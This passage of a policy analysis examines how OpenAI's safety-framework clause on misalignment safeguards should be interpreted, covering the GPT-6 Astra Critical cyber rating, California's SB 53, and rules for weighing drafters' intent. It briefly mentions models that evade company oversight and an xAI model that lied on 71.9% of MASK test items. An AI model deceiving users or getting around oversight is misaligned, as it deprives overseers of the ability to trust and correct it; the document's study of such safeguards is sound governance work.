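The rating also raised the question of whether OpenAI had kept its promise to halt development. OpenAI had paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the July incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. Read literally, "further development" includes smaller-scale training. OpenAI could reply that the halt was required only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had been specifying them throughout August. An outsider cannot easily check this against the framework, because its appendices describe safeguards for High capability but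 not for Critical. OpenAI decided that its new safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### Later versions of the clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. That was a forecast rather than a firm promise, and it does not seem to have come true. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra under the threshold it had written in 2025. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

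By then, OpenAI had moved its legal commitments to a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May and designated as its framework for the purposes of California's law. It has no counterpart to the clause disputed in February, but repeats the Critical cyber threshold almost word for word, including "all severity levels," as the top tier of cyber risk. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

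OpenAI also promised to publish a log of changes to the new document, with reasons for them, within thirty days of any material update. If it keeps that promise, anyone disputing a revised clause will have an explanation written when OpenAI adopted the wording, which nobody had for the clause on misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI still seems to follow the February explanation. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for internal use "[g]iven Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously." Mentioning both capabilities fits the narrow reading but does not prove that both are necessary. Astra would have needed safeguards during development in any case, because it was Critical.

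OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's protections for internal deployment. If OpenAI applies them to every model rated High in cyber capability, regardless of the model's autonomy, it will be doing much of what the Midas Project thought the 2025 wording already required.

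## How much weight drafters' intent deserves in AI safety commitments

Judging from the document alone, the clause on misalignment safeguards more likely covers every model with High cyber capability, but a fair reader could limit it to models that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI's account of what it intended could therefore decide the question, if that account deserves any weight. Courts have reasons to consult drafting records, but most of those reasons depend on how legislatures and treaty conferences work, and companies work differently.

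### One author, and readers who had no vote

| | Statute | Treaty | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Legislators and staff with competing aims | Governments with competing interests | One company |
| Drafting record | Reports, hearings and debates, mostly public | Drafts and minutes, in varying detail | Internal, apart from what the company publishes |
| Who adopts it | The legislature, by a vote | The states that sign and ratify | The company's leaders |
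| Who can change it | The legislature, by another vote | The parties together | The company alone |
| Who settles disputes | Courts | The parties, courts and tribunals | The company, unless a regulator or court steps in |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, though the board can reverse the decision. This removes much of Radin's difficulty with finding a shared intention among several hundred legislators, because one person can easily have an intention. That person may still have approved a long table without thinking about autonomy, just as senators approve bills without thinking about each clause.

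A company, however, drafts its commitments without opponents present. Members of Congress can object to a committee report before they vote, and treaty delegates can contradict one another in the minutes. Nobody outside OpenAI could dispute its understanding of the clause in April 2025, because nobody outside knew of that understanding.

Judges sometimes follow a legislature's intent over a statute's wording because the legislature may take years to amend the statute. OpenAI can amend its framework whenever it likes, so there is less need to let its drafters' intent override its wording.

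The framework's readers also matter. OpenAI wrote that it needed accountability inside and outside the company so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers can trust in our adherence." Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's case, that the major US AI companies promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would keep to their frameworks. Outsiders have to be able to work out for themselves what a document published to earn their trust means, so OpenAI's stated purpose is an argument against relying on what it privately meant.

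### What outsiders can see of the drafting

The public evidence about a framework's drafting consists mainly of launch posts, change logs, interviews and essays by people who worked on it. In its 2025 launch post, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy among the capabilities it was still researching, but that does not show whether the cyber safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. No such condition appears in the change log's twelve entries.

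OpenAI probably has better evidence in its files. It promised in the framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and the group reviews changes to the framework itself. A recommendation from early 2025 might explain why the cyber row has a misalignment entry and the biology row does not. OpenAI cited no such document in February 2026.

Personal accounts can be more candid. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He later explained why the company had dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His account is weak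 evidence of what the old policy's words meant, because he was defending its replacement. It is better evidence of how such commitments affect the people who apply them, since he had little to gain by admitting the pressure. OpenAI's explanation in February made its obligations depend on whether a model lacked a capability, the same judgment Karnofsky said was under pressure.

The drafters are also hard to identify. In February, OpenAI wrote of "our intended meaning" without naming anyone who held that intention in 2025. The post announcing its later legal framework lists only the company as author (OpenAI, 2026).

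The people who wrote a clause may also leave or change jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. Even if the report is right, it does not show that the clause's authors left. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the clause was not ambiguous. But Adler left before OpenAI published the 2025 version, so he is a well-informed reader of the clause rather than a known author.

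If one of the actual drafters left the company and agreed with Adler, the drafter's account would conflict with the company's official one. In the partnership case, the Delaware court treated the general partner as the same author even after its owners changed. That approach makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a text, but a drafter's first-hand account is usually better evidence of what the drafters were thinking than a spokesperson's, after allowing for any grudge or financial interest.

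### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 makes some of these questions legal ones. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the Act. The Act's main duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes their approach to ten subjects. One is the risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, which is also the subject of the disputed clause.

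The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements.

SB 53 separately forbids large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply has no such exception. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed that the clause had an autonomy condition, the exception would protect its statement that it had complied, but the belief would not by itself excuse a failure to comply. What the company thought its words meant is therefore directly relevant to whether it made a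 misleading statement, and much less relevant to whether it broke the duty to comply.

The Act has no rule for interpreting a framework, but its legislative findings offer some guidance. According to one, the state needs mandatory reporting to "provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information." A framework whose meaning depended on unpublished intentions would serve that aim badly. Even a textualist could use this finding, because it is part of the enacted text.

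The duty to justify changes creates another difficulty for OpenAI. If its note of 5 February materially altered the clause, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a modified framework and a justification, but it had no such duty if the note only explained what the clause already meant. Calling the note a clarification therefore had legal consequences, and whether it was one depends on which reading of the clause is correct.

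This assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under the Act. Since 28 May 2026, that role has belonged to the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of the California law. It is less clear which document had that role between 1 January, when the law took effect, and 28 May. In February, Nolan described the commitments in dispute as legally binding. In the reply she reported, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that another document applied. By July, Nolan was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, which fits the change in May but does not settle which document applied in February.

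OpenAI wrote that the two documents together "describe OpenAI's practices," and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how the company decides on releases. A court could reasonably use the Preparedness Framework as context for an unclear term in the legal document. It would need a stronger reason to treat every clause of the framework as enforceable.

Anthropic had separated its documents earlier. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect it published a compliance framework that was much less detailed than its voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic has praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. As a result of this separation, many of the most detailed promises now appear in documents that the companies do not offer as their legal frameworks, so courts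 may never rule on what those promises mean.

Even where the law applies, its penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the Act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more, and it also depends on how people read the company's promises.

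### Following the drafters

If readers simply followed the drafters, they would accept OpenAI's explanation, since nobody has produced a draft or a witness to contradict it. The best reason to follow the drafters is that they knew which danger they had in mind. If a commitment is read more widely than they intended, engineers could spend months guarding against something a model cannot do while more urgent work waits.

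But this rule would also let a company add exceptions that nobody else could have anticipated. Gallagher describes a framework in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Its staff may honestly have been thinking of chatbots when they set the threshold. Still, Gallagher argues that a model that acts as an agent may pose a greater risk of loss of control, and a reader of the rule as she describes it would not have expected an exception for such a model.

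Accepting OpenAI's account of its intention would not necessarily clear it either. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI needed the safeguards even on its own reading, because it could not rule out that the model was highly autonomous. He would treat that doubt as OpenAI treated its doubt about cyber capability. This is a sensible safety policy but a less certain reading of the document, because the 2025 framework has no High threshold for autonomy. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it has given models the higher rating when in doubt "out of an abundance of caution," which is not a promise to do so every time.

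### Following the public meaning

Readers who followed the public meaning would set aside OpenAI's explanation and adopt the broader reading of the clause, though the choice would be fairly close. This rule suits a document meant to earn the trust of people who had no part in writing it, because they can check the company's conduct against the text without judging whether the company is sincere.

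Mowshowitz thinks the clause was clear and that OpenAI broke it, but he writes that enforcing SB 53 in this case means "punishing OpenAI for having a good initial set of commitments" and for being honest that it had not met them. A company that expects to be held to every word of its commitments has a reason to commit to less. OpenAI's legal framework, published less than four months after the accusation, contains no counterpart to the disputed clause. The timing does not prove that the dispute caused the omission, and Anthropic had produced its own thinner document before the dispute began.

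Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project has a partial answer. He told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company picks its own safety plan, may revise it whenever it needs to, and only has to avoid breaking it or being dishonest about it. The plan's public meaning therefore binds a company only until the company rewrites the text. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have amended the clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and published its reasons up to thirty days later. But an amendment would have looked like dropping a safeguard, while a clarification let OpenAI maintain that it had never promised one. Because a clarification looks so much better for the company, readers have good reason to check whether it is really an amendment.

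Critics would have to accept the same rule when it helped OpenAI. The Critical cyber threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels," and the more natural reading of those words makes that part of the threshold harder to reach. A critic who relied on the plain words in February could not disregard them in July in favor of the drafters' concern about dangerous models.

### Admitting evidence under two conditions

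A third rule would admit drafting evidence only if the text was ambiguous and the evidence predated the dispute. Adler, Calvin and Mowshowitz all thought the clause was clear, while OpenAI called it ambiguous. All four gave their opinions when the answer already affected whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

Better evidence comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in which an outside critic was already unsure about the autonomy condition in 2025. The critic complained in a note that working out what OpenAI meant required "exegesis" and that the result was confusing. The critic also called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety," and so was unlikely to be inventing doubts for the company's benefit. This shows that the ambiguity was real. It also suggests that the first condition can be applied in practice by checking how careful readers understood a clause before anyone had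 a stake in it, which judges can rarely do with statutes.

The second condition should be reworded to exclude anything a company writes once it has a decision to defend. If it only requires that material predate the dispute, it might admit OpenAI's February note, which OpenAI published with the model, before Nolan reported the Midas Project's accusation. But OpenAI already had a release to justify when it published the note. The new wording excludes the note and admits the launch post and the change log, which do not settle the question. Interpreters then have to rely on the text, which better supports the broader reading.

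OpenAI could change that result by releasing a draft or a Safety Advisory Group recommendation from early 2025 that stated the autonomy condition. It would have to release the related papers too, because a company that controls its archive can publish only the draft that supports its position. If some of the papers were too sensitive to publish, an outside auditor could check the full set.

This rule seems the best of the three, because it allows honest evidence of intention without rewarding explanations that a company writes when it needs them. It also gives companies a reason to explain a clause when they adopt it. SB 53 already requires developers to publish a justification for changes to a framework, which is a kind of drafting record written close to the time of the change. The Act does not require one for a framework's original wording, which included the disputed clause.

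Under this rule, if OpenAI's explanation is true but the company kept no record, readers will hold it to a promise it did not mean to make. That seems acceptable, because OpenAI chose the words and only it could have changed them.

### A document that tells its reader how to use its authors' reasons

Drafters can also say in advance how much their intentions should count. Anthropic did this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its AI model Claude to think and behave. Where the constitution needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's wider intentions. Anthropic thus treats its reasons as a normal part of interpreting the constitution, while the Vienna Convention makes preparatory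 work a supplementary means of interpretation.

That instruction makes sense for Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to act as the company intends, so a literal reading that defeated that intention would be a failure for both. Much of Anthropic's reasoning also appears in the constitution, where Claude and the public can read it before any dispute arises.

The same instruction would work badly in a promise to outsiders, because they cannot check a company's wider intentions, and the company could describe those intentions however it liked once accused of breaking the promise. A narrower instruction would avoid this problem, such as OpenAI's statement in the Preparedness Framework that its examples of safeguards should not be "construed as a definitive checklist." OpenAI could also have written that the risks described in each row limit the safeguards required in that row. That sentence would have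 given it a strong case for the narrower reading, and readers would have seen it in April 2025.

### Whether a company's statements should count only against it

Some critics might prefer a one-sided rule, under which a company's statements about its framework can bind it but not excuse it. Johnston's argument in July fits this rule because it used OpenAI's own autonomy condition against the company.

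One argument for such a rule is credibility. A company that reads its own promise narrowly saves money or time, so its reading is weak evidence of what the promise meant. A broad reading is more believable because the company gives up those savings. The rule also protects people who rely on an assurance, as Lord Steyn's estoppel reading of *Pepper v Hart* would. In the introduction to its February system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards." Someone who compared that sentence with the table in the Preparedness Framework could have concluded that the misalignment safeguards were in place. OpenAI could reply that it explained its position later in the same document, which is a fair answer to readers who reached the explanation.

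The one-sided rule has the same flaw as Steyn's, because the same clause would require different things depending on who quoted OpenAI's explanation of it. The rule might also make companies less candid. OpenAI volunteered the note about ambiguity, and admitted alongside it that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report. If such disclosures could only be used against a company, its lawyers would advise it to disclose less. SB 53 requires some reporting, but a company can comply in very few words.

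A strict version would also give too much weight to careless remarks. Sam Altman's post about the High rating, for example, was less guarded than the system card. The system card is better evidence of the company's position, even though the post is more damaging to OpenAI. *Kisor* offers a useful limit here because it has judges defer only to an agency's official position.

A more moderate rule keeps the persuasive part of the argument. Readers can give more weight to a statement against the company's interests, as they would with any witness, while reading the clause the same way for everyone. They can also hold a company to its official interpretation in later cases, because others may have relied on it. Under this rule, OpenAI's note could not excuse the release it accompanied, but it did commit OpenAI to misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any later model with both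 High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Before OpenAI could rely on the autonomy condition, it would have to write the condition into the framework, as it promised in February, and give its reasons.
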